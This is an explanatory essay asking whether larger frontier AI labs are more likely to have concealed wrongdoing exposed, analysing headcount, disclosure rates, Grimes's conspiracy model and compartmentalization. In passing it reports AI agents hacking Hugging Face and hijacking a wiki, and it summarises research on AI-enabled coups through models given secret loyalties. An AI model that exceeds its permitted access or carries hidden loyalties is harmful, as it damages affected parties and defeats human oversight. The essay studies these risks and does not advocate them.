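# Does a larger frontier AI lab make concealed wrongdoing more likely to be exposed?

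## What the claim says and what it assumes

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. A common argument is that a large lab cannot hide serious wrongdoing for long, because each additional employee is another person who might reveal it. On this view, the labs' rapid growth is a kind of safeguard.

Take two labs, one with 5,000 employees and one with 50. Each tests a new model before release and gets the same bad result: with a little effort to get round its safeguards, the model gives very effective help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. The leaders of both labs release the model anyway and tell the public that it passed. (A version of this case, without the false announcement, appears in LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide to the subject from a legal research institute.)

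Fewer people may know about the result in the larger lab than in the smaller one. Most people would guess that the larger lab's leaders run the greater risk, because they have a hundred times as many employees who might fall out with a boss or confide in a friend. But running the test may have taken six people in either lab. If only those six and three executives saw the result, the large lab's other 4,991 employees have nothing to reveal. The 50 people in the small lab may share one floor of an office, and all of them may have heard about the result within hours.

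The argument also comes in two strengths, which people tend to confuse. The comparative version is that exposure is more likely at the large lab than at the small one. The absolute version is that exposure at the large lab is likely. The comparative version could be true while the absolute one is false, because having a hundred times the staff might raise a very small chance of exposure to one that is still small.

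The question matters because few outsiders can look inside a lab. For now, the labs alone decide what the public hears about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI let in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for six days, and critics complained that METR got too little time and access. Inspection is growing. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices, and both California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission have opened inquiries. Still, researchers who visit for six days depend heavily on what the lab chooses to show them, whereas employees are there all year. Slow progress on inspection is less worrying if headcount alone makes exposure likely,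 but otherwise the public is relying on a safeguard that may not exist.

### Wrongdoing, disclosure and exposure

Concealed wrongdoing means conduct that breaks the law, a public commitment or a basic duty of safety, and that the lab's leaders or a group within the lab keep from outsiders. The definition is deliberately wider than crime because, as LawAI points out, a company that releases a model after a test like the one above may not have violated any law or regulation. It excludes most of what labs keep secret. A lab that guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its training methods from competitors is protecting a trade secret, and an employee who gives those to a rival has not exposed wrongdoing.

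An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with access to non-public information. A disclosure occurs when an insider tells someone inside or outside the lab who could act on the matter. Exposure occurs when the wrongdoing is credibly established outside the lab, no matter who revealed it.

Disclosure and exposure can each happen without the other. An employee who reports the failed test to a manager has made a disclosure, but if the manager tells no one else, there is no exposure. Outsiders can also discover wrongdoing themselves. Independent researchers, not insiders, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site, which Nolan says the company had reportedly known about for months. So the number of scandals that become public is a poor measure of how many insiders spoke, and vice versa.

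A disclosure, in which an insider reveals hidden facts, also differs from a public warning about risks or policies that outsiders can already see. The dispute over OpenAI's exit contracts in 2024 included both. The disclosure was the news, described by LawAI, that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between giving up vested shares and signing broad agreements not to disclose information or criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms. Current and former employees then wrote an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI, which was advocacy. The union drive at Google DeepMind's London office is closer to the open letter. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) traces the drive largely to concern over the Israeli military's use of the company's technology.

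The argument about headcount assumes that some staff would be brave enough to pass on confidential information, such as a test result. If staff often speak out, that is some evidence that they would, since it suggests that they aren't simply cowed. But a person can criticise a known policy at little legal risk and still never disclose anything confidential.

### Where an insider can take it

An employee's most immediate option is to tell a manager. The manager can quickly correct an honest mistake, but may also be one of the people hiding wrongdoing. An internal hotline, typically run by legal or compliance staff, bypasses the manager and may let the employee stay anonymous, but the report still goes to people the company pays.

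The board of directors can normally dismiss the executives. How independent an audience it is for employees' concerns depends on who picks its members. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes an unusual arrangement in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A separate company formed by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on other stockholder matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. An Anthropic employee who distrusts the founders can therefore write to a board on which most members owe their seats to someone else, though those directors might not act on the letter.

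Among recipients outside the company, only a regulator or prosecutor has the power to demand documents. A journalist can reach the public faster but has to rely on what sources hand over. An outside safety group may be better able than either to judge whether a failed test is as bad as it looks, but it has no power to compel anything. An insider can also resign publicly and give the reasons, which counts as a disclosure if they include facts that outsiders lacked and otherwise only as a warning.

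In California, where most of the labs have their headquarters, the law protects whistleblowers from dismissal if they go to the government or report within the company, but not if they go to the press or a private group, according to Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI whom Nolan quotes. His comment came shortly after OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Early reports did not establish what they had shared, so it is unclear whether it concerned wrongdoing. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports the researchers' complaint that their dismissal will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

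### How big the labs are

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the number from the company's registration filing. The workforce had grown 5.6-fold in 21 months, from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year. These early figures are uncertain, since Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026), an outside estimate, gives 617 for 2023, about double Pasricha's later number. The sources agree much better for recent dates. Revelio Labs gives 4,747 for June 2026.

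OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year, according to Pasricha. By March 2026 it had 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026). That article is a Reuters story relaying the Financial Times, whose sources were two people with knowledge of the plan. If hiring came close to that target, the March figure is well out of date. Google DeepMind's staff is harder to count because it is a division of a much larger company, but Steinhorn puts its London office alone at 1,200.

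The lab of 5,000 in the example is about the size of Anthropic today, and the lab of 50 is smaller than Anthropic was at the start of 2023. If the headcount argument is right, keeping a secret at Anthropic has become much harder in under four years.

A lab's total headcount may overstate how many employees are in a position to notice concealed wrongdoing. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) says the planned hires include engineers and researchers, but also sales staff and specialists who help businesses use OpenAI's tools. Sales staff seldom see unpublished safety results. Teams responsible for risk can also be small. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes a responsibility team of roughly 90 people, which Google was moving out of DeepMind and into the part of the company that handles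 lobbying and public policy. Some staff worried that the move would reduce the team's independence and make it worse at spotting dangers in new models.

Many employees are also very new. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) cites an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that median tenure at Anthropic is about nine months. If that is right, half the staff could have no first-hand knowledge of anything that happened there a year ago.

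AI agents also do a growing share of the work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, AI agents worked six interactive hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A lab can now do far more work without adding anyone who might later describe it to a regulator, and the people nominally in charge of a project may not have read its findings.

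### Five premises

The argument involves three quantities. N is the headcount, the number of people who work at the lab. K is the number of people who know, meaning those with enough information to recognise the wrongdoing and describe it to someone else. The disclosure rate, p, is the chance that one person who knows makes a disclosure in a given period, normally a year. Newspapers report N, but the argument depends on K and p, which nobody publishes.

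To get from a larger N to likelier exposure, one has to assume five things.

1. More staff means more people who know. K has to rise when N does, though not necessarily in proportion. Labs can break the link through compartmentalization, which means restricting information to those who need it for their task, so that few people see the whole.

2. The people who know recognise a wrong. Somebody can have every fact about the failed test and sincerely think that the test was too strict. A group that has waved through several such results may stop noticing them; normalization of deviance is the term for the process by which a group comes to treat repeated departures from its own standards as acceptable.

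3. Each of them has some chance of disclosing, and this chance does not fall as the lab grows. It might fall through diffusion of responsibility, the weakening of each person's felt duty to act when others could act instead. It might also fall if a richer company can threaten worse retaliation, meaning harm done to a person because of a disclosure, from exclusion to dismissal, lawsuits or loss of shares.

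4. Those chances are independent, so that one person's decision to disclose tells us nothing about another's. Colleagues watch each other, which makes this doubtful from the start. Under pluralistic ignorance, people privately object but stay silent because they take others' silence for agreement. Influence can run the other way too, when one person's decision to speak emboldens the rest.

5. A disclosure leads to exposure. Somebody has to receive the report, believe it, and establish it outside the lab.

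If all five premises hold, we can calculate the odds of exposure by treating each person as a separate chance, and the odds rise quickly as the number of people grows. But if the first premise is false and K stays at nine whether the lab employs 50 people or 5,000, the extra staff don't change the odds. If the third is false, growth could make exposure *less* likely, because a falling p can outweigh a rising K.

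If people's decisions to speak aren't independent, that weakens the claim less. When those who know mostly speak or stay silent together, adding another person can still raise the chance that somebody speaks, but by less than the calculation implies, and not at all in the extreme case where everyone decides alike. The comparative version of the claim would still hold, weakly, but the absolute version would lose most of its support.

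The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook, because people usually imagine insiders disclosing wrongdoing to a journalist. If most insiders start with a manager or a hotline, exposure depends on what the lab does with the report, and on whether the insider tries elsewhere if the lab does nothing. Size could matter here too, because a lab of 5,000 people can afford a compliance department, which may investigate the failed test properly or may be good at suppressing the complaint.

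## The calculation that treats each employee as an independent chance

If all five premises hold, the chance that a secret gets out depends only on K, p and the number of years, t. Each person who knows discloses with probability p in a given year, and so stays silent with probability 1 − p. Because we are assuming that people decide independently, we can multiply. Two people both stay silent for a year with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and K people all stay silent with probability (1 − p)^K. Over t years that becomes (1 − p)^(Kt). The chance of at least one disclosure is what remains:

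1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

Suppose each person who knows has a one in a thousand chance of speaking in any year (p = 0.001, an invented rate). If 100 people know, the chance that all of them stay silent for a year is 0.999^100, or about 0.90, so the chance of a disclosure is roughly 10%. If 1,000 people know, it is 63%. Ten times the people give less than seven times the chance, because with more people it is more common for two or more to speak in the same year. When K × p is small, where K is the number of people who know, this overlap is rare, and doubling K roughly doubles the chance of a disclosure.

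At the same rate, a lab in which all 5,000 employees knew about the failed weapons test would have a 99% chance of a disclosure within a year. If only the six testers and three executives knew, the chance would be 0.9%. In the lab of 50 where everyone knew, it would be 4.9%, more than five times as high as in the large lab where only nine people knew.

### Too many people

Philosophers made the argument long before anyone attached numbers to it. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, discussed the theory that agents of the BATF, the US agency that polices firearms and explosives, knew in advance about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and covered this up. He found it implausible that neither guilt nor self-interest would lead even one member of the local office to tell somebody, if only a lover or a relative. He wrote that modern bureaucracies have "too many people with too many different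 agendas to be easily controlled."

This is the most natural form of the headcount argument, but it infers exposure from talking with little support. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) replied that nobody knows how many such secrets people tell their lovers, since most of those lovers would not pass them on. Hagen also doubted Keeley's supporting claim that even military and intelligence agencies are plagued with leaks, since those agencies run covert operations all the time and the public hears about few of them.

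Keeley's second argument was about how conspiracy theories grow. When the FBI investigates and finds no cover-up, a believer has to add the FBI to the plot, and then the reporters who also found nothing, until the theory involves an absurd number of people. But Ross (2022) pointed out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that conspirators don't have to recruit investigators they can fool. The executives in the example don't need to let an outside evaluator in on the secret, because they can leave the failed test out of the file they hand over.

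### Grimes's estimate

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the argument is by a physicist then working in cancer research at Oxford. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show how unlikely it is that anyone could have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer. His formula for the chance that a conspiracy has failed after t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

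where exp(x) means e^x, and e is about 2.718. N is the number of conspirators here, so it does the job of K. The inner part, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year, on purpose or by accident. He treats this as the average number of leaks per year and puts it into the Poisson formula, the standard one for rare events that occur independently at a steady rate.

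Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. PRISM was the National Security Agency's (NSA) mass collection of internet data, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, US Public Health Service doctors observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld penicillin after it was known to work, until Peter Buxtun, an employee of the service, exposed them in 1972. The FBI's forensic laboratory used pseudo-scientific tests that helped convict innocent people, and Frederic Whitehurst, who worked there, went public in 1998. For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the scandal came out, and solved for p.

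The last two columns below apply each p to the example lab, using the simpler formula derived above.

| Case | People counted | Years hidden | p per year | One-year chance if 5,000 know | One-year chance if 9 know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 2.0% | 0.004% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 2.1% | 0.004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 71% | 0.2% |

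He chose the lowest of the three values, about 4 in a million, because it most favors the conspirators. At that rate, a lab whose 5,000 employees all knew the secret would have about a 2% chance of exposure per year. The cumulative chance of exposure would take 34 years to reach 50%.

The 2% figure implies that a big lab can keep a secret, so citing this paper to show the opposite is a mistake. But the figure isn't evidence that labs are good at keeping secrets, because it depends so much on the choice of scandal that we can learn very little about a lab from it. Grimes meant his p as a floor, and the FBI case gives a value 60 times higher, at which the fully informed lab would probably be exposed within the year.

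### What "untenable" means

Grimes calculates how many people a conspiracy can involve before its chance of exposure reaches 5%. The limit is 2,521 people for a plot meant to last five years and 1,257 for one meant to last ten. He writes in the abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable and prone to failure". Most readers will take this to mean that such a conspiracy will probably be exposed, which implies a much higher chance than the 5% used to set the limits.

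With exactly 1,000 people, his formula gives a 4% chance of exposure over a decade. It takes about 170 years to reach even odds.

Oxford University's press release, *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016), left out the 5% threshold and said only that for a plot to last five years "the maximum was 2521 people". A 5% limit makes some sense as advice to a plotter, since a 5% chance of prison might well deter an executive from a cover-up. But an executive who went ahead would still have a 95% chance of getting away with it.

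For the moon landings and the other theories, he uses a stricter standard, a 95% chance of exposure. The theories reach that threshold within four years only because he assumes very large numbers of conspirators, such as all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak.

### A ceiling in the formula

The formula also contains a mathematical mistake. Its inner part is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and L therefore can't exceed 1 − e^(−t), however many people are involved. That ceiling is 63% after one year, 86% after two and 95% after three. Even if a million conspirators were each certain to talk within a year, the formula would still give a 37% chance that the secret lasts the year.

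The formula uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the average number of leaks in a year. If a million people were each certain to leak once a year, there would be a million leaks, but the formula would count only one. If we use N × p for the average instead, the ceiling disappears and the result is almost exactly the simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

This explains why his estimated time to a 95% chance of exposure is 3.7 years for 405,000 climate conspirators and still 3.15 years for 736,000 vaccine conspirators, since no group of any size can get below three years. It also makes the answer depend on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, converted p to a weekly rate and found that a plot by drug companies with 886,640 employees would reach 95% in 45 weeks. In the yearly version, the same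 plot would take about three years.

For a lab of 5,000 employees with p at 4 in a million, both formulas give 2%, so the mistake changes almost nothing. It matters for huge groups or high values of p, where it makes conspiracies look safer than they would be.

Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published five weeks after the paper, fixed the original equation, which was wrong whenever the number of conspirators changed over time, for example because some died. The equation even allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall from one year to the next. The corrected version adds up the yearly risk as the group shrinks. With this change, the largest group that could cover up a single past event with at most a 5% chance of exposure within ten years rose from about 650 people to 1,328. The correction left the ceiling in place and did not affect results for groups of constant size, including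 everything above about the lab.

### Estimating p from secrets that came out

We know about all three scandals because they were exposed. Ross and Hagen both object that these may be the badly kept secrets, and that no sample can include the well-kept ones. The resulting error could be very large. If one of 100 secrets of equal size comes out within six years, the true chance of exposure over that period is about 1%. A researcher who sees only the exposed secret, and assumes that its chance of exposure had reached 50% by then, will overestimate p by a factor of about 70.

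Grimes acknowledged the possible bias but thought his other choices were cautious enough to outweigh it. He also noted that even a small conspiracy like Watergate came out quickly. His first point has some force, because he counted far more conspirators than there probably were. Watergate doesn't help, since it is another secret we know about because it was exposed.

Ross goes further and argues that there is no feasible way to estimate p. Studying more exposed cases would repeat the bias, and an experiment would have to recruit people as dishonest as real conspirators and threaten them with ruin if they talked, which no ethics board would allow. That conclusion is probably too pessimistic for a lab. The people who know about a failed safety test may be ordinary employees who had no part in hiding it, and researchers do measure how often ordinary employees report wrongdoing.

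### Counting whole organisations

The 30,000 people in the PRISM case were the entire staff of the NSA. For Tuskegee, Grimes used the present-day number of officers in the whole Public Health Service, although the study belonged to its much smaller venereal disease division. He did this deliberately, because a larger group makes each member seem less likely to talk, which lowers p.

Hagen objects that the size of an institution is a poor guide to how many of its people know a secret, and suggests that a few hundred might have been enough to fake a moon landing. He also reports the philosopher M R. X. Dentith's criticism that no conspirator exposed any of the three scandals. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst each found out about something that other people were doing. This is a problem for a model that assumes conspirators reveal the secret, but less of one for the headcount argument, which includes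 everyone who knows, whether or not they took part.

The overcounting does change what p means. A rate calculated from everyone on the payroll already includes the chance that a given employee knows anything. Multiplying it by a lab's headcount, as in the 2% figure, assumes that knowledge spreads as widely in the lab as it did in the NSA. Multiplying it by the nine people who saw the failed test gives an answer that is far too low, because all nine know. If Grimes had counted only the 28 FBI examiners who did the discredited hair analysis, p would have been about 0.4% a year, roughly 1,000 times the value he used. At that rate, nine people would have a 4% chance of a leak per year, which is higher than his figure for 5,000 people.

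Even the durations are disputed. Grimes dated the start of the Tuskegee secret to 1947, when the doctors began to withhold penicillin, but Hagen dates it to 1932 because the doctors deceived the men about their illness from the beginning. Using 40 years instead of 25 lowers p to 2.6 in a million and the fully informed lab's chance of exposure to 1.3% a year.

Hagen wants to stop people dismissing conspiracy theories out of hand, and the article is much too generous to some of them, including the claim that officials hid a link between vaccines and autism. The objections to the three estimates don't depend on any of that.

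### Leaks that exposed nothing

The cases Grimes used contradict his assumption that one leak is enough to end a conspiracy. Hagen lists people who spoke about the NSA's surveillance before Snowden did, among them Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney. Their accounts got some coverage but led to little. Snowden brought documents. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, and a group of Black professionals that included another Public Health Service employee sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, with no result. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors over about five years.

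By the definitions used here, all of these were disclosures, but most exposed nothing. Grimes's estimate of p is therefore closer to a rate of exposure per employee, and the disclosure rate in the same organisations must have been higher.

If each disclosure has a chance q of leading to exposure, and these chances are also independent, we can replace p with p × q in the simple formula. With p = 0.001, 1,000 people have a 63% chance of producing a disclosure within a year. If one disclosure in ten leads to exposure, their chance of exposing the secret in that year is about 10%.

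### Small groups and short secrets

The argument applies only weakly to small groups. Ross put 100 conspirators into Grimes's formula and found that it would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Over a single century, the chance is about 4%. A better estimate of p would greatly shorten that time, but a small group would still be less likely to be exposed than a large one.

In 2021, Grimes answered a version of this objection, that only a few people inside each organisation need to know. He replied that this can't work for a scientific fraud, because other scientists check the results. The reply covers part of the lab example. Once the model is on sale, outside researchers can test it and may find that it helps with biological weapons. But only the people who were there, or the records they kept, can establish that the leaders had already seen this result and lied about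 it.

Even if large conspiracies always come out eventually, they may not come out soon, as Ross points out. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, adds that a conspiracy may need only temporary secrecy to succeed. Hagen's possible example is the propaganda for the Iraq war, since wide acceptance that it had been orchestrated came too late to matter. A lab that wants to beat a rival to market may need secrecy for only a few months. With p at 0.001, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people who know will disclose the secret within three months is only 22%.

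The formula overstates the risk of exposure over long periods because it assumes the same chance of disclosure every year, however long people have stayed silent. Ross objects that somebody who has kept a secret for years will probably go on keeping it. Suppose that one person in a hundred is a talker, with a 10% chance of speaking each year, and that everybody else will never speak. The average chance per person in the first year is still 0.001, so 100 people who know still have about a 10% chance of a disclosure in that year. Over ten years the standard formula gives 63%, but this mixture gives 48%, because a group that happens to contain no talkers will never produce a disclosure. Ross also objects that the powerful members of a conspiracy can threaten the rest, so people's decisions aren't independent.

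### What survives

These criticisms don't change the direction of the effect. If more people know, and each is as likely to speak as before, a disclosure becomes more likely. Hagen, the harshest of these critics, agrees that a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed, all else being equal.

When p is small, the chance of a disclosure depends almost entirely on K × p, so it hardly changes if K doubles while p halves.

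Solving the formula for p shows how willing to speak people would have to be for the absolute version of the claim to hold. For an even chance of a disclosure within a year, p would have to be only 0.07% if 1,000 people know, 0.7% if 100 know, and more than 7% if only the nine people who saw the failed test know.

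## How many people in a lab know

Suppose 20 people at a lab of 500 work on a project its leaders are hiding, and nobody else knows about it. If the lab grows to 5,000 and the team stays at 20, N rises tenfold but K doesn't change. With p at 0.001, the invented rate used above, the chance of a disclosure within a year stays at 2.0%. If everybody at the lab had known, the chance would have risen from 39% to 99%.

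Secrets rarely stay within the team doing the work. If one in a hundred of the other employees also finds out, about 25 people know in the lab of 500 and about 70 in the lab of 5,000, and the yearly chance of exposure rises from 2.5% to 6.7%. So exposure is more likely in the larger lab if even a small share of the other employees find out, though in this example ten times the staff makes it less than three times as likely. The work determines the size of the team, but leaders can more easily control how many others find out.

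### Walls inside a company

Compartmentalization usually combines several measures. An access list names the people who may open a project's files. A code name lets the team book rooms and order equipment without revealing what the project is. A separate floor or building stops people from overhearing. Under a need-to-know rule, employees have to show that their job requires the information they ask for, regardless of seniority.

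These measures also break a secret into fragments, none of which looks wrong alone. In the example of the failed weapons test, the three executives could tell the six testers that engineers had fixed the model and another team had retested it. The testers would then know about the bad result but believe that somebody had dealt with it. The staff who write the announcement would hear only that the model had passed. This one lie would reduce K from nine to three. A suspicious tester could ask to see the second result, but a need-to-know rule would give the executives a respectable reason to refuse.

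People who know only a small part of the wrongdoing may rarely become whistleblowers. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers they studied knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, though their sample includes only people whose reports succeeded.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known attempt to keep K far below N. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. He thought this also made people more productive by keeping them on their own tasks. Many of the scientists objected that science couldn't succeed under such a rule.

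The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Many more people worked on it in total, because turnover at the big sites was high. Construction at Hanford, where the project made plutonium, lost an average of 20% of its workers a month. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945.

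Hardly any Manhattan Project workers knew what the project was for. *Life* magazine estimated in 1945 that a few dozen men understood its full purpose and that perhaps a thousand others knew the work involved atoms. The rest watched dials and threw switches without knowing why. These figures are a magazine's guess, but even if the true numbers were ten times as high, more than nine in ten workers at the project's peak did not know they were working on atomic energy. That also explains how the secret could survive such high turnover, since most of the people who left did not know it.

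Army investigators still handled more than 1,500 cases of leaks or loose talk, according to the official history described in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). That is about one case for every 320 people who worked on the project, although some of those who talked were outsiders. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, and some were not leaks. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

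An outsider once put many of the fragments together. In March 1944, John Raper, a reporter for the *Cleveland Press*, published a story about a "Forbidden City" in New Mexico. He based it on rumours he heard in Santa Fe about a camp of scientists near Los Alamos, as Wellerstein explained in an interview for WQXR's *Manhattan Project*. The project still stayed secret for another 17 months.

The most damaging leaks went to the Soviet Union. Three of the best-known spies, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, worked at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. At most a couple of thousand people worked there, according to Wellerstein's figures, which was under 2% of the bomb project's workforce at its peak. Three spies from so small a group would be very unlikely if spies had come evenly from the whole workforce. This suggests that access to the secret matters more than headcount,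 though Soviet intelligence also had good reason to concentrate on that site.

These disclosures didn't expose the project to the public, because Soviet intelligence didn't want to publicise what it was getting. American officials wrote in 1944 that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out, as the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* recounts. They identified Fuchs only in 1950, and Hall's spying stayed out of public view for decades. When Truman hinted to Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon, Stalin already knew about it, while the administration had officially told only seven members of Congress. Similarly, an employee of an AI lab could sell its methods to a rival while the public learns nothing about a failed safety test.

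The Manhattan Project differed from an AI lab in several ways. Its workers could get ten years in prison for talking, and government censors asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy. The official history credits the secrecy mostly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, which an AI company can't count on. Most of those who knew also thought the work was right, so they saw no wrongdoing to report. The project is therefore good evidence that K can be tiny in a huge organisation, but we can learn little from it about how often people at a lab would speak if they knew of wrongdoing.

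The Manhattan Project also gives the headcount argument some support. An official history quoted in Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Were Leaked* describes a modest security system that was good enough until the project expanded rapidly in 1942. Hiring tens of thousands of people and signing contracts with many companies then "tended to weaken security", even with the Army enforcing the rules.

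### Information limits at the labs

OpenAI develops its main projects under a system called "tenting", which limits information about a project to people cleared for it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that while OpenAI was building o1, an early reasoning model code-named Strawberry, team members could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also introduced biometric locks and kept internal systems off the internet unless someone explicitly approved a connection.

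Anthropic's published security measures focus on the model weights. In May 2025 it announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold them. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that researchers at Google DeepMind faced tougher vetting before they could publish and a six-month embargo on papers about generative AI that the company considered strategic. These rules restrict what outsiders learn, but colleagues may still read the work.

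Labs have good reasons to limit what each employee can see. Anyone who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. If the model can help build a biological weapon, protecting the weights from theft is itself a safety measure. OpenAI reportedly tightened its rules faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Restricting what teams share with each other would do little against distillation, since a rival can collect the output by using the public product. But it does help protect training methods, which an employee could describe to a competitor.

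A lab with no internal limits on access to information would be easier to steal from, and employees who want more openness have to accept that risk or find a way to avoid it. One way is to separate the dangerous details from the conclusion. Very few people should be able to read the full record of how a model helped design a weapon. But a lab could tell every employee that the model failed its biological weapons test without revealing how to make a weapon or making the weights easier to steal. A lab that hides even that result from its own safety staff needs a justification other than security, such as the fear that a premature result will mislead people or reach the press.

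Control over computing power can also stop researchers from uncovering wrongdoing. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing credits and access to technology before they can start a project, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said it often refused requests from researchers outside its work on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. The reported motive is commercial, not concealment. But if a researcher heard a rumour about the failed test and wanted to repeat it on an unreleased model, the people who could refuse the request might include those who had hidden the first result.

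### How knowledge gets around

But several things spread knowledge further as a company grows. Software engineers work in shared code, so a colleague on another team may come across a test script or log file that its owner never meant to show anyone. People ask for help in chat channels with hundreds of members. A project that once needed only its own engineers may come to involve lawyers, security staff, press officers and computing budget staff from outside the project team. A lawyer who reviews a false safety statement may understand the wrongdoing better than the engineers do.

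Shared systems can also help a company find whoever talked. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* cites a report in The Information, based on one source, that OpenAI's security team gives news articles to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, Slack messages and email. The chatbot looks for files or channels that contain the leaked information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

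If such a tool works, its effect depends on K. A list of 400 people who could have read a document is too long to help an investigator much, but if only nine could have read it, each of them knows that the investigator would need to interview only nine people. Compartmentalization may therefore lower the odds of disclosure in two ways, by reducing K and by giving each remaining person more reason to fear discovery. The simple formula leaves out the second effect because it holds p constant.

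K grows over time as people transfer or leave and others replace them. If four of the 20 people on a secret project leave each year and four newcomers replace them, 36 people will know the secret by the fifth year. At the invented rate, the chance of a disclosure over five years is 13%, compared with 9.5% if the same 20 people had stayed throughout. Some people who leave the lab may also find it easier to talk because it can no longer dismiss them, although it may still have other ways to hurt them.

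This works only while the wrongdoing continues and each newcomer has to learn about it. Nobody needs to tell new staff about a single failed test that executives hid two years ago. When the people who knew leave, their replacements inherit a record that the model passed. If tenure at Anthropic is as short as Kedrosky estimates, most of the people who know about a past event there could soon be former employees. They would still count towards K, but they might have no documents and no easy way to check what they remember.

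### Work that needs fewer people

All of these routes assume that people do the work, but AI agents already do much of it at Anthropic. If ten people using agents can run a project that once needed 500 engineers, the chance of a disclosure within a year falls from 39% to 1.0% at the invented rate, even if the lab has hired hundreds of people for other jobs.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider an extreme case, the seizure of a country, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They point out that anyone attempting this has always needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse orders or warn somebody. A leader whose AI systems can do the same work no longer needs their cooperation.

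"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey that one person. Somebody with enough control over training could give models secret loyalties, which the models would carry into every organisation that later used them. Or a handful of people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade or hack far better than anyone trying to stop them. The second case especially would begin inside a lab, where the main obstacle might once have been the number of engineers who understood the training process. The paper recommends rules against using AI in this way, audits of models for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for more than one group.

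Lying about a test result takes far fewer people than staging a coup, so automation has fewer people to replace. In the running example, agents could replace the six testers, perhaps leaving one employee to supervise them, which would cut K from nine to four. The largest reductions would come in projects that used to take hundreds of people for years, which are the cases where the headcount argument was strongest.

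Automation can also help expose wrongdoing, because agents produce logs of what they did, and these can be far more complete than anyone's memory. A lab can easily deny a former employee's claim if all they can say is that a test went badly. It is harder to deny a log that shows the date, the model version and the answers. One person with access to the logs could therefore provide evidence that previously took several witnesses. But someone has to read the logs, and the people hiding the result may decide who can open them and how long the company keeps them.

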